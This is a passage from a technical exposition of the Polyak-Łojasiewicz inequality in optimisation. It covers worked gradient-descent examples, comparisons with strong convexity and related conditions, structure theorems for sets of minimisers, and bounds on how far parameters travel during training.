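Since f* = 0, the PL ratio at (u, v) is u² + v², the squared distance from the origin. On the solution curve uv = 1, it is at least 2. Outside a disc of radius r around the origin, the loss satisfies the PL inequality with μ = r². This bound holds even where the curvature turns negative just beyond the solution curve, as at (1.01, 1.01).

The PL inequality does not hold globally, because the origin is a saddle where the gradient vanishes but the loss is 1/2, which makes the ratio zero. Some runs converge to this saddle. From (1, −1) with η = 0.2, symmetry keeps u = −v, and the loss falls from 2 and levels off at 1/2. Other runs that start near the saddle are only slowed. From (0.01, 0.01), the ratio is 0.0002, and ten steps lower the loss by less than 1%.

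A run from (2, 0) with the same step size avoids the saddle. The largest curvature along its path is about 4.3, so η = 0.2 is below 1/L.

| Step | (u, v) | PL ratio u² + v² | Loss | Bound with μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 0.4) | 4.16 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (2.016, 0.48) | 4.29 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 3 | (2.019, 0.493) | 4.32 | 0.00001 | 0.004 |

The PL ratio rises at each step and never drops below 4, so the theorem guarantees that the loss shrinks by a factor of at least 5 each time. The loss is half the square of the error uv − 1, which goes from −1 to −0.2 at the first step, so the loss actually shrinks by a factor of 25 at that step and by more after that.

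The starting loss of 0.5 equals the loss at the saddle at the origin, so a theorem that required the PL inequality at every point with loss at most 0.5 would not cover this run. The run still converges because it moves away from the origin.

### Least squares and a non-convex function

Every least squares problem is globally PL. Take f(w) = (1/2)||Aw − b||², whose Hessian AᵀA is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues λ1, …, λp. Choose a minimiser w* and let z1, …, zp be the coordinates of w − w* along the eigenvectors. Then

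f(w) − f* = (1/2)Σ λᵢzᵢ² and ||∇f(w)||² = Σ λᵢ²zᵢ².

Directions with eigenvalue zero, which blocked the contraction argument, contribute nothing to either sum. In every other direction, λᵢ² is at least λᵢ times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, so the PL inequality holds with μ equal to that eigenvalue. This is true even if the equations have no exact solution. For the loss (1/2)(w1 + w2 − 1)², the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so μ = L = 2 and κ = 1. One gradient step with η = 1/2 reaches the line of minimisers.

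Karimi and colleagues showed in 2016 that logistic regression, a standard method for classifying data into two groups, satisfies the inequality only on bounded sets. For example, when w is large, the one-parameter loss log(1 + e^(−w)) and the size of its slope are both close to e^(−w), so the PL ratio is about e^(−w)/2, which tends to zero as w grows.

The same paper gives the example f(w) = w² + 3 sin² w, which is PL on the whole line but not convex. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2w, ranges from −4 to 8 and is negative for w between about 0.96 and 2.19. A classical analysis requires positive curvature, so it could not cover even the interval from −1 to 1. But the slope, 2w + 3 sin 2w, is zero only at w = 0. The PL ratio, half the squared slope divided by the height above the minimum, is smallest near w = 2.2, where the slope is about 1.55, the height is about 6.8 and the ratio is about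 0.176.

That minimum ratio is the largest valid μ. Karimi and colleagues gave the smaller value 1/32, and Garrigos and Gower proved 1/40 by elementary estimates. Smaller values also give valid bounds, but looser ones. With η = 1/8, gradient descent from w = 3 reaches w = 0.017 in eight steps. The bound guarantees the same reduction in the loss only after about 400 steps with μ = 0.176, and after about 2,300 with μ = 1/32. Even the bound with 0.176 is loose, because that constant is the ratio at the worst point on the line and the run passes the region around that point in a few steps.

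Checking the condition for a new function can be hard. Karimi and colleagues list this among the criticisms of their work, and note that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. For example, (v − u²)² and (v − 1)² are both PL with μ = 2. Their sum is zero at (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, 1), but it also has a stationary point at (0, 1/2) with value 1/2, so it is not PL. A loss that sums errors over many training examples therefore need not be PL, even if every term is.

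### Flatter minima and the Łojasiewicz exponent

Łojasiewicz's more general inequality allows other powers of the height:

||∇f(w)|| ≥ c(f(w) − f*)^θ, with c > 0 and θ between 0 and 1.

The PL inequality is the Łojasiewicz inequality with θ = 1/2 and c = √(2μ). For f(w) = w⁴, the slope has size 4|w|³ = 4f^(3/4), so θ = 3/4. The PL ratio is 8w², which vanishes at the minimum. As w shrinks, the factor by which each gradient step is guaranteed to reduce the loss approaches 1, so no single factor below 1 works for the whole run.

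Along gradient flow, df/dt ≤ −c²(f − f*)^(2θ). When θ = 1/2, the loss falls at a rate at least proportional to its height f − f*, so the height decays at least exponentially. When θ is larger, the height decays at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/(2θ − 1)). For w⁴ this is 1/t², which matches the exact solution 1/(1 + 8t)² from w = 1. For w⁶, θ is 5/6 and the rate is t^(−3/2). As the even power increases, θ approaches 1 and the rate approaches 1/t. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) presents PL as the strongest case in a broader family of inequalities, and contrasts its linear rate with the sublinear rates that generally hold at the weak end of the family.

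An exponent θ below 1/2 would give even faster convergence, but Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues prove that no non-constant L-smooth function can have one. L-smoothness caps ||∇f||² at 2L(f − f*). An exponent below 1/2 would require ||∇f||² to be at least a constant multiple of (f − f*)^(2θ), which exceeds this cap close to the minimum because 2θ < 1. The function |w|^(3/2) has θ = 1/3, but it is not L-smooth because its second derivative is infinite at zero.

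The PL inequality also distinguishes the three cases of (1/2)w1² + c·w2⁴ that linearisation could not. With c = 0, the function is PL with μ = 1. With c = 1, its PL ratio along the w2 axis is 8w2², which tends to 0 at the minimum, so PL fails near it. With c = −1, the origin is a saddle, which a PL function cannot have.

Most losses used in practice satisfy some version of the general inequality near each critical point. Łojasiewicz's theorem covers networks built from analytic functions such as tanh. Garrigos and Gower cite a similar result for piecewise polynomial functions, which include the squared loss of a ReLU network. The inequality in these theorems uses the value of f at the nearby critical point instead of f*, so it can hold near bad local minima. The theorems also don't give the exponent or the constant. A proof of exponential convergence for a particular model must show that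 θ is 1/2 and that the critical point is a global minimum.

### When μ is very small

At a workshop in 2015, before the paper on PL appeared, Francis Bach pointed out that the constant μ can be so small that the exponential bound is worse than the ordinary 1/k bound for convex functions for any realistic number of steps. In least squares, μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which can be extremely close to zero.

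For a convex loss with η = 1/L, both bounds apply:

f(w(k)) − f* ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^k (f(w(0)) − f*) and f(w(k)) − f* ≤ L||w(0) − w*||²/(2k).

How the two bounds compare depends on the distance from w(0) to a minimiser w*. The convex bound compares best when the initial height is (L/2)||w(0) − w*||², the largest that smoothness permits. In that case the convex bound equals the initial height divided by k. The table shows how many steps guarantee a given reduction in the loss under each bound.

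| Remaining fraction of the initial height | PL bound, κ = 10³ | PL bound, κ = 10⁸ | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 4,600 | 460 million | 100 |
| 1/10⁶ | 13,800 | 1.4 billion | 1 million |
| 1/10¹² | 27,600 | 2.8 billion | 1 trillion |

With κ = 10³, the exponential bound becomes tighter than the convex one after about 9,100 steps. With κ = 10⁸, this takes about 2.1 billion steps. After a million steps at κ = 10⁸, the exponential bound guarantees a 1% reduction, while the convex bound guarantees a millionfold reduction.

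Bach objects to the bound, not the algorithm. Consider f(w1, w2) = (1/2)(w1² + 10⁻⁸w2²), for which L = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁸. From (1, 1) with η = 1, the first step sets w1 to zero and cuts the loss by a factor of about 100 million. The bound based on the global PL constant guarantees a reduction of only one part in 100 million for that step. From the second step on, the guaranteed reduction is within a factor of 2 of the actual one, but by then the remaining loss is negligible for most purposes.

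Letting the constant change from step to step fixes part of this problem. Each line of the proof uses the inequality at a single point, so step k multiplies the height by at most 1 − ημ(k), where μ(k) is the PL ratio at w(k). At (1, 1) that ratio is almost exactly 1, and the resulting bound matches the large first drop. For a model that can interpolate its data, f* is 0, so we can compute the ratio from the current loss and gradient norm. However, we can compute each ratio only once the run reaches that point, so predicting convergence in advance still requires a lower bound on the ratios.

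The convex bound is not available for non-convex losses. Chewi shows that L-smoothness alone guarantees that the smallest gradient norm over the first k steps is at most √(2(f(w(0)) − f*)/(ηk)), but the point with that gradient could be near a saddle or a poor local minimum. If the PL inequality also holds, the loss must converge to f*, however small μ is, and the gradient norm bounds the remaining loss through f(w) − f* ≤ ||∇f(w)||²/(2μ). This bound can be weak when μ is small. With μ = 10⁻⁸, a gradient norm of 0.001 guarantees only that the loss is within 50 of its minimum.

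A proof that some positive μ exists therefore shows that the loss converges to its minimum, but gives almost no information about how far the loss falls in a fixed number of steps. After k steps, the global bound guarantees a substantial reduction only if κ is at most roughly k.

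## How the condition relates to strong convexity and what shape it forces on the minima

Many convergence proofs for strongly convex functions still work when one puts the PL inequality in place of strong convexity. A function f is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (μ/2)||v − w||² for all w and v.

If f is twice differentiable, this means that no Hessian eigenvalue is below μ at any point. Such a function has exactly one minimiser.

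Strong convexity implies PL with the same μ. For a fixed w, the quadratic lower bound that strong convexity gives on f(v) is smallest at v = w − ∇f(w)/μ, where it equals f(w) − ||∇f(w)||²/(2μ). So f* ≥ f(w) − ||∇f(w)||²/(2μ), which rearranges to the PL inequality. The converse fails because least squares losses are PL even when their minimisers form a line, and a strongly convex function has at most one minimiser.

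Recent work has shown that PL and strong convexity are closer than this example suggests. In suitable coordinates, a smooth loss that is PL everywhere is bowl-shaped in the directions across its set of minimisers. PL restricts the set itself far less, so it can be curved and can have any dimension below p.

### The hierarchy of conditions

By 2016, researchers had proposed more than half a dozen relaxations of strong convexity under which gradient descent still converges linearly. Most refer to the minimiser w̄ nearest to w, so dist(w, S) = ||w − w̄||. If several minimisers are equally near, the inequality must hold for each. For L-smooth functions, each condition in the table implies the one below it.

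| Condition | What must hold at every w | A function that satisfies it but not the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | the inequality above, for every v | |
| Restricted secant inequality | ∇f(w)·(w − w̄) ≥ μ dist(w, S)² | w² + 3 sin² w |
| Error bound | gradient norm ≥ μ dist(w, S) | the spiral function below |
| PL | half the squared gradient norm ≥ μ(f(w) − f*) | none, since the two are equivalent |
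| Quadratic growth | f(w) − f* ≥ (μ/2) dist(w, S)² | the function with slope w(w − 2)²/(w² + 1) |

The restricted secant inequality requires −∇f(w) to point at least partly towards the nearest minimiser. The error bound constrains only the size of the gradient. Quadratic growth does not involve the gradient, and it is the only condition in the table that does not guarantee linear convergence to a global minimiser.

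Karimi and colleagues published a single chain of this kind in 2016, without establishing whether more of its conditions coincide. Their 2026 version, worked out with the help of Google's Gemini, compares ten conditions and gives a counterexample wherever one does not imply another. The chain now splits into two branches between strong convexity and the restricted secant inequality. Essential strong convexity requires the strong convexity inequality only between points that share a nearest minimiser, so it allows many minimisers, as in half the squared distance to the interval from −1 to 1. Strong quasi-convexity requires f, on the segment between any two points, to stay below the larger of its two endpoint values by a quadratic margin, which forces a unique minimiser. The function w²/2 − cos w + 1 satisfies strong quasi-convexity but not essential strong convexity, because its curvature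 drops to zero at w = π. If f is convex as well as L-smooth, all the conditions listed below strong convexity in the table become equivalent.

The equivalence of PL and the error bound had a sceptical early audience. When Karimi and colleagues presented their work at a workshop in 2015, Ruoyu Sun objected that PL seemed to cover much the same functions as the older error bound. Sun was right. Under PL, gradient flow from w reaches S after travelling at most √(2(f(w) − f*)/μ), so S cannot be further away than that, which is quadratic growth. Chaining this with PL gives

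(μ/2) dist(w, S)² ≤ f(w) − f* ≤ ||∇f(w)||²/(2μ),

and the two ends are the error bound with the same μ. In the other direction, L-smoothness gives f(w) − f* ≤ (L/2) dist(w, S)², and the error bound then yields PL with constant μ²/L. The constant can therefore drop by a factor of κ, so a proof that starts from the error bound may predict a much slower rate.

### A descent direction that points away from the solution

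In one dimension PL implies the restricted secant inequality, so a function that separates them needs at least two parameters. Karimi and colleagues give one that they call the "toilet flush". With r the distance from the origin and θ the angle, it is

f(r, θ) = r²(1 + 0.5 sin(θ − 10 log r)).

The only minimiser is the origin. The sine term adds a spiral valley to the bowl r², and the valley's walls are so steep that they can outweigh the bowl's inward slope. At (0.981, −0.196), which is at distance 1 from the origin, ∇f(w)·w is about −3.1, so the descent direction points away from the minimiser.

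Gradient flow from there first moves outwards, to a distance of about 1.12 from the origin. It then enters the valley and follows it inwards, and each full turn multiplies that distance by about 0.53. The PL ratio never falls below about 0.010, so the loss decays exponentially from the start, though slowly. A convergence proof that relied on the distance to the minimiser shrinking would fail at the start of this run, where that distance grows.

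### Growth without a usable slope

Quadratic growth is weaker than PL because a function can be high without being steep. The function

f(w) = w²/2 − 4w + (3/2) log(w² + 1) + 4 arctan w

is zero at w = 0 and at least 0.095w² everywhere, so it has quadratic growth. Its slope is w(w − 2)²/(w² + 1), which also vanishes at w = 2, where the loss is 0.84. Gradient flow from w = 3 approaches 2 and gets no further.

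Quadratic growth does not imply PL even when every stationary point is a minimiser. Karimi and colleagues construct a function with quadratic growth whose only stationary point is its minimiser, but whose PL ratio tends to zero along a sequence of points going to infinity. They did not settle whether this can also happen on a bounded region, and report that Gemini led them to incorrect proofs both that it can and that it cannot.

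A function can grow at least quadratically away from its only stationary point and still fail the PL condition. One example is the function with f(0) = 0 and slope w sin²(log|w|) + w³. It is L-smooth on any bounded interval, its slope is zero only at w = 0, and f(w) is at least 0.07w². But at the points w = e^(−kπ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …, the sine is zero and the slope is only w³. The PL ratio there is at most 7w⁴, which tends to zero as the points approach the minimiser. The counterexample depends on the second derivative having no limit at w = 0, where it oscillates ever faster.

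### Four equivalent conditions when second derivatives are continuous

Rebjock and Boumal proved that if f is twice continuously differentiable, then PL, the error bound and quadratic growth are equivalent near any minimiser. Passing from one condition to another may shrink the neighbourhood, but the constant can be kept arbitrarily close to μ, whereas the general argument could lose a factor of κ. Under the same assumption, the restricted secant inequality is also locally equivalent to them, so the spiral function cannot have a continuous Hessian at the origin.

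Each of these conditions is also equivalent to the Morse-Bott property, which holds when, near the minimiser, S is a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive definite in every direction perpendicular to it. The Hessian is always zero in directions tangent to a surface of minimisers, so it can't be any closer to positive definite when minima are not isolated. The loss (1/2)(uv − 1)² has this property on the hyperbola uv = 1, where its minimisers lie, because the Hessian's eigenvalues there are zero along the curve and u² + v², which is at least 2, perpendicular to it.

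A Taylor expansion derives PL from the Morse-Bott property. The other direction is harder, because the PL inequality contains nothing about surfaces. The proof begins with the eigenvalues. Let λ > 0 be a non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimiser w*, with unit eigenvector v. At w* + tv, for small t, the height above f* is about (λ/2)t² and the gradient is about λtv. The PL inequality becomes

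(1/2)λ²t² ≥ μ(λ/2)t²,

which gives λ ≥ μ. So the Hessian at a minimiser has zero eigenvalues and eigenvalues of at least μ, with nothing in between.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian change continuously along S, so none can cross the gap between 0 and μ. The number d of non-zero eigenvalues is therefore the same at all minimisers near w*. We still need to show that S fills all p − d flat directions. Let Z be the set of points near w* at which the gradient has no component along the d curved eigenvectors of the Hessian at w*. This condition gives d independent equations, so Z is a smooth surface of dimension p − d by the implicit function theorem. Z contains the nearby minimisers because the whole gradient vanishes there.

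Near w*, Z contains no points outside S, so the two sets coincide there. Close to S, the gradient at w is approximately the Hessian at the nearest minimiser times the displacement from that minimiser, so it lies almost entirely along the curved eigenvectors. The error bound guarantees that the remainder is small compared with the gradient. At a point of Z, the components along the curved eigenvectors are zero, so the whole gradient must be zero, and under PL the point is a minimiser.

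In the same work, Rebjock and Boumal show that a three times continuously differentiable function satisfies PL near a minimiser if it satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality there with an exponent between 1/2 and 2/3. If a loss with this smoothness satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality but not PL, its exponent must therefore be above 2/3, such as 3/4 for w⁴.

### Minimisers that form a cross

The function

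f(u, v) = u²v²/(u² + v²), with f(0, 0) = 0,

is zero exactly on the two coordinate axes, so S is a cross, which is not a smooth surface at its centre. Its PL ratio is 2(u⁶ + v⁶)/(u² + v²)³, which equals 1/2 on the diagonals and approaches 2 near the axes. The function is therefore PL on the whole plane with μ = 1/2. Rebjock and Boumal, who credit the example to Christopher Criscitiello, use it to show that their theorem needs continuous second derivatives.

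If the Hessian were continuous at the centre of the cross, it would have to be zero there, because the gradient vanishes along both axes. But at every other point of the cross it has an eigenvalue of 2, for the direction across the arm, and the eigenvalues of a continuous Hessian cannot jump from 2 to 0. PL must therefore fail for a twice continuously differentiable loss wherever the set of minimisers crosses itself, as it can in neural networks.

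If the function is less smooth, S can have almost any shape, such as a solid square, a circle or two separate points. Garrigos proved in *Square distance functions are Polyak-Łojasiewicz* (2023) that the squared distance to any closed set satisfies a version of PL that also covers points where the function has no gradient. Where the gradient of (1/2) dist(w, S)² exists, it is w − w̄, so its length is the distance to S and the PL ratio is 1.

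### The shape of S when PL holds everywhere

Continuous second derivatives and a global PL inequality together rule out most of these shapes. Ben Nejma proved that if a twice continuously differentiable function on R^p is globally PL and S is bounded, then S is a single point and the function is strongly convex in some neighbourhood of it. After posting the paper, Ben Nejma learned that Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had already given this result in a blog post, with a similar proof.

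The proof uses the end-point map π, which sends each starting point to the minimiser that gradient flow reaches from it. Under PL this map is continuous, and it leaves every minimiser where it is. For a minimiser w, the point π((1 − s)w) therefore moves continuously from w to π(0) as s goes from 0 to 1, and it stays in S throughout. Moving all the minimisers this way at once shrinks S to one point within itself, which means that S is contractible. By the local theorem, S is also a smooth surface with no edge. A bounded surface of this kind with dimension 1 or more, such as a circle or a sphere, is never contractible, so S has dimension zero and consists of one point.

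By the same argument, some earlier examples had to violate PL somewhere because their sets of minimisers are not contractible. The loss (1/2)(w1² + w2² − 1)² has a circle of minimisers, and the hyperbola uv = 1 has two separate branches. Both examples violate PL at the origin, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is 1/2. The inequality can still hold near S, because the theorem covers only contractible regions that gradient flow never leaves, and a ring around the circle, for example, is not contractible.

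Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, went on to describe the whole function. If f is infinitely differentiable and globally PL on R^p, then

f(w) = f* + ||φ(w)||²,

where φ maps R^p to R^k and k is p minus the dimension of S. The map φ is a submersion, meaning that its k-by-p derivative matrix has rank k at every w. Up to constants, then, every such f is the squared loss of a model with k outputs that can fit its targets exactly and whose outputs one can always adjust independently, to first order.

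Each point w has two new coordinates, the minimiser π(w) where its gradient flow ends and a position φ(w) in a k-dimensional cross-section on which the loss is a round bowl. For the loss (v − u²)², φ(u, v) = v − u² and the set of minimisers S is the parabola v = u².

The converse is false, since a sum of squares of this form need not be PL. For example, φ(w) = arctan w is a submersion because its derivative is never zero, but the PL ratio of arctan² w is 2/(1 + w²)², which tends to zero as |w| grows. A positive lower bound on the smallest singular value of φ's derivative matrix would guarantee PL.

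Boumal and colleagues also determined which sets can occur as S. It must be contractible, and every contractible smooth manifold occurs, up to diffeomorphism, for some PL function on any Euclidean space of higher dimension. If S has one or two dimensions, it is diffeomorphic to a line or plane, and a smooth change of coordinates turns f into f* plus a sum of squares of some of the coordinates. If S has three or more dimensions, it need not be diffeomorphic to a Euclidean space. For example, the Whitehead manifold is contractible but not diffeomorphic to R³. Adding one parameter that does not affect the loss removes this complication.

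Assuming only that every stationary point is a global minimiser does not guarantee that the set of minimisers S is connected. The function (u²v − u − 1)² + (u² − 1)² has only two stationary points, (−1, 0) and (1, 2), and both are global minimisers. Its set S is therefore disconnected, so the function cannot be globally PL. The PL ratio tends to zero as u approaches 0 with v close to (1 + u)/u², where the surface flattens out at a height of about 1.

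The theorem also implies that, for any smooth, globally PL function f, some way of measuring distances on R^p makes f convex along the corresponding shortest paths. This does not make f easier to minimise, because the theorem's coordinates come from gradient flow, and finding them requires knowing where the flow ends. The coordinates also don't preserve the condition number. For example, (1/2)(w1² + 10⁻⁸w2²) has κ = 10⁸ in the original coordinates but κ = 1 in the new ones.

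### Losses that are PL only below each height

A global PL inequality forces the gradient to grow without limit as the loss does, and many ordinary problems violate this. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, considers logistic regression with a single parameter w and two examples: input 1 with label 0, and input 2 with label 1. The loss is

log(1 + e^w) + log(1 + e^(−2w)).

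The loss has one minimiser, near w = 0.42. Its slope tends to 1 as w → ∞ and to −2 as w → −∞, while the loss grows without bound, so the PL ratio tends to zero in both directions.

Sontag replaces global PL with a semiglobal version. For every height ρ, the inequality must hold with some positive constant at all points where f(w) − f* ≤ ρ, but this constant may shrink towards zero as ρ grows. The logistic loss above and a standard problem in continuous-time control both satisfy this condition. Sontag proves that the representation as f* + ||φ||² and the description of the possible sets S still hold. One of the two proofs is short. It rescales the loss values to turn f into a globally PL function with the same minimisers, then applies the earlier theorem.

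Not all of the quantitative guarantees carry over. Quadratic growth now holds only near S, and a run that starts at a high loss can make slow progress at first. In Sontag's scalar control example, the loss is (1 + w²)/(2w) for w > 0. Gradient flow from a large w first lowers the loss at a nearly constant rate of about 1/4 per unit of time, and the decay becomes exponential only near the minimum.

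The assumption about small heights is essential. The function e^(−w) has a non-zero slope at every height but no minimiser. Its PL ratio tends to zero as the function approaches its infimum, as does that of the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)). Sontag's result therefore does not cover logistic regression when some parameter setting separates the two classes perfectly.

### Is PL "basically" strong convexity?

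Karimi and colleagues report, and partly accept, the criticism that PL functions are "basically" strongly convex. Along gradient trajectories leading away from a solution, a PL function behaves like a strongly convex one. The structure theorems make this precise for smooth losses. The curvature perpendicular to S is at least μ at every minimiser, and the starting points that flow to the same minimiser form a cross-section on which the loss is a bowl, up to a change of coordinates. If the minimiser is unique, the loss is strongly convex around it, so PL excludes smooth losses with a unique minimiser and a degenerate Hessian there.

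But the objection overlooks what happens along S. For any smooth function g of one variable, consider

f(u, v) = (v − g(u))².

Ben Nejma gives this family to show that S need not be flat. The PL ratio is 2(1 + g′(u)²), so f is globally PL with μ = 2 however much S, the graph of g, bends. With g(u) = u², S is a parabola. A curved S rules out convexity, so f is not convex near any minimiser, let alone strongly convex.

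In an overparameterised model, this freedom applies to most directions in parameter space. In the earlier example with a million parameters and 50,000 outputs, strong convexity would allow no flat directions, while PL leaves at least 950,000 free. PL therefore does not determine which solution training reaches. Ben Nejma's title calls PL "essentially" no more general than strong convexity, but the paper applies the word only to the topology of the level sets, not to global optimisation behaviour.

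Strong convexity also allows faster convergence than the PL condition. Momentum methods need only about √κ steps on strongly convex functions, but Yue, Fang and Lin (2023) proved in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* that methods using only gradients need a number of steps proportional to κ on some PL functions.

### PL functions do not add up

The sum of two strongly convex functions is strongly convex, and adding a convex function to a strongly convex one preserves the property too. PL has no such rule. The earlier counterexample, (v − u²)² + (v − 1)², fails because of a false stationary point, but a sum can also fail at the minimiser itself. Take

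f(u, v) = (v − u²)² + v².

Each term is globally PL with μ = 2. Their sum has one stationary point, the origin, where both terms are zero. So the sum has no saddle point or poor local minimum, and a model with these two errors could fit its data exactly.

The Hessian at the origin is diagonal, with entries 0 and 4. Since S is a single point, every direction is perpendicular to it, so the Morse-Bott property would require both entries to be positive. One is zero, so the property fails, and PL therefore fails near the origin too. We can check this directly on the curve v = u²/2, where the loss is u⁴/2 and the gradient is (2u³, 0). The PL ratio there is 4u², which falls from 0.04 at u = 0.1 to 0.0004 at u = 0.01. Near the minimum, gradient descent slows down as it does on w⁴.

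The cause is that the two valleys, the parabola v = u² and the line v = 0, are tangent at the origin, so a small move along u changes neither error to first order. If we replace the parabola with the line v = u, the valleys cross at an angle, and the sum (v − u)² + v² is a positive-definite quadratic, which is strongly convex. The derivative matrix of the model's outputs (v − u², v) has two identical rows, (0, 1), at the origin, while that of (v − u, v) has independent rows. Whether a loss that sums many squared errors is PL near an exact fit therefore depends on how the derivatives of the outputs relate to one another, and can't be determined from the individual terms alone.

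## What the condition implies for the parameters themselves

Two runs on the same PL loss can come equally close to its minimum value and still end far apart, because the set of minimisers S may contain points that are far from each other. The exponential bound on the loss does not directly determine where the parameters go. The table shows when each of five claims about gradient descent holds, assuming that the loss is L-smooth and has a minimiser, and that the step size satisfies η ≤ 1/L.

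| Claim | Linear least squares | Convex losses | PL losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss converges to f* | yes, linearly | yes, like 1/k | yes, linearly |
| The distance to S tends to zero | yes, linearly | yes | yes, linearly |
| The parameters converge to one point of S | yes, linearly | yes, perhaps very slowly | yes, linearly |
| The start and S determine that point | yes | no | no |
| The distance to every minimiser falls at every step | yes | yes | no |

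PL implies quadratic growth, which bounds the squared distance to S by 2(f(w) − f*)/μ, so the distance tends to zero as the loss approaches f*. Convergence to a single point needs a separate argument, since the iterates could approach S while continuing to move along it. As Karimi and colleagues point out, their 2016 paper dealt only with the loss, but Polyak had already proved in 1963 that the iterates converge linearly to a particular solution.

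### Why the parameters settle

Take gradient flow first, and let ε(t) = √(f(w(t)) − f*). By the chain rule, dε/dt = −||∇f||²/(2ε). The PL inequality gives ||∇f|| ≥ √(2μ)·ε, so

dε/dt ≤ −√(μ/2)·||∇f||.

The flow moves at speed ||∇f||, so ε falls by at least √(μ/2) for every unit of distance travelled. Since ε starts at √(f(w(0)) − f*) and cannot go below zero,

path length ≤ √(2(f(w(0)) − f*)/μ).

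A path of finite length has an end point, and that point lies in S because the loss there is f*. Applying the same bound from time t onwards shows that the remaining distance is at most e^(−μt) times the original bound. For the one-parameter loss (μ/2)w², the bound is exact. The bound also rules out the behaviour of w²/(1 + w⁴), where the loss falls to its infimum while the parameter goes to infinity.

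For gradient descent, one can add up the steps. Step k has length η||∇f(w(k))||. L-smoothness bounds the gradient norm by √(2L(f(w(k)) − f*)), and the loss shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ημ each time, so

||w(k+1) − w(k)|| ≤ η√(2L(f(w(0)) − f*)) · (1 − ημ)^(k/2).

These bounds form a geometric series with a finite sum. The iterates therefore converge to some point w∞, and summing the tail of the series gives

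||w(k) − w∞|| ≤ (2/μ)√(2L(f(w(0)) − f*)) · (1 − ημ)^(k/2).

The exponent is k/2 because the loss near S grows like the squared distance to S. With η = 1/L, reducing this bound on the distance tenfold takes about 4.6κ steps, twice as many as reducing the bound on the loss tenfold.

The length bound also determines how far from the starting point the PL inequality has to hold. Proofs about neural networks use the bound to show that the iterates stay in a region where the inequality holds.

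### A loss on which the parameters circle for ever

Smoothness alone does not make the parameters settle, even if they stay in a bounded region. *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (2015) describes an infinitely differentiable function in the plane with a gradient flow that approaches every point of a circle again and again. Inside the unit circle, and away from its centre, one function that behaves this way is

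f(r, θ) = e^(−1/(1 − r²)) · [1 − a(r) sin(θ − 1/(1 − r²))], with a(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴).

On the circle and outside it, f is zero, which is its minimum.

A flow that starts on the spiral θ = 1/(1 − r²) stays on it. The sine vanishes there, so the loss is e^(−θ), and each full turn divides it by about 535. As the loss falls to zero, r tends to 1 and the angle θ grows without limit, so the distance to S tends to zero but the parameters never converge. The loss falls roughly like 1/t, so the parameters slow down, and by time one million the angle has reached only about 14, a little over two turns.

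Near the circle, the slope along this spiral is about equal to the loss, so the PL ratio is about half the loss and tends to zero. If the PL inequality held with some μ > 0, each turn, of length about 2π, would lower √f by at least 2π√(μ/2), so the spiral could make only finitely many turns before √f reached zero.

The example depends on f being smooth but not analytic. Rebjock and Boumal recall Łojasiewicz's theorem that a gradient flow on an analytic function either converges to a point or diverges. Łojasiewicz's inequality with any exponent θ below 1 makes the path length finite, so PL is stronger than necessary for convergence to a point, but it also gives an exponential rate.

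The problem persists with discrete steps. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives a counterexample for gradient descent itself. It uses spirals on the unit sphere in three dimensions, each winding towards a circle of latitude, and a smooth function for which each gradient step moves an iterate on a spiral to the next point of that spiral.

### How long the path can be

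The geometric series proves convergence but overestimates the distance travelled. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2021), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, imitate the flow argument instead and follow √(f − f*) from step to step. The basic decrease of (η/2)||∇f||² per step, combined with PL, gives

||w(k+1) − w(k)|| ≤ √(8/μ) · (√(f(w(k)) − f*) − √(f(w(k+1)) − f*)).

Adding these inequalities cancels the intermediate terms, so the total length is at most √(8(f(w(0)) − f*)/μ), which is twice the bound for gradient flow. With η = 1/L, the geometric series gives a bound √κ times as large as the one from adding the inequalities.

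Since f(w(0)) − f* is at most (L/2) dist(w(0), S)², the flow travels at most √κ times the distance from w(0) to S, which is the length of the shortest possible route. Gradient descent travels at most 2√κ times that distance. Gupta and colleagues credit the result for the flow to earlier work by Jérôme Bolte and others. The best previous factor for gradient descent was 2κ, so with κ = 10⁴ the factor drops from 20,000 to 200.

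The factor 2κ came from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), who obtained a sharper result for squared losses in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*. They assume that the singular values of the derivative matrix DF lie between α and β in a ball around the starting point, and that DF does not change too much there. The lower bound gives PL with μ = α². They prove that gradient descent with a suitably small step size fits the data exactly and follows a path of length at most 4||F(w(0)) − y||/α.

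The outputs change by at most β per unit of distance in parameter space, so every exact solution is at least ||F(w(0)) − y||/β from the start. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi divide the upper bound on the path length by this minimum distance and conclude that the path is at most 4β/α times as long as the distance to the nearest solution. Smaller steps improve this factor to β/α, which corresponds to √κ because curvature near a solution scales with the square of DF.

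It is not known how much of the √κ is real. Gupta and colleagues prove that for p ≥ 6 and κ ≥ 216 there is a PL function and a starting point for which the flow's path is at least

min(√p/(6 log p), κ^(1/4)/(6 log κ))

times the distance to S. Their function is a sum of identical one-variable functions, each equal to x² near its minimum and much flatter further out. They stagger the starting coordinates so that one coordinate at a time leaves the flat part and drops to zero while the others barely move. The path then runs roughly along the edges of a cube, when the shortest route is its diagonal.

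This lower bound is informative only for very badly conditioned problems. Even at κ = 10⁸ it gives a factor of 0.9, which is weaker than the trivial bound of 1, since no path is shorter than the distance to S. In simulations of the construction, Gupta and colleagues found a factor closer to 3κ^(1/4)/log κ, or about 16 at κ = 10⁸, where the upper bound is 10,000. They left open whether the worst case grows like κ^(1/4), like κ^(1/2) or at some rate in between.

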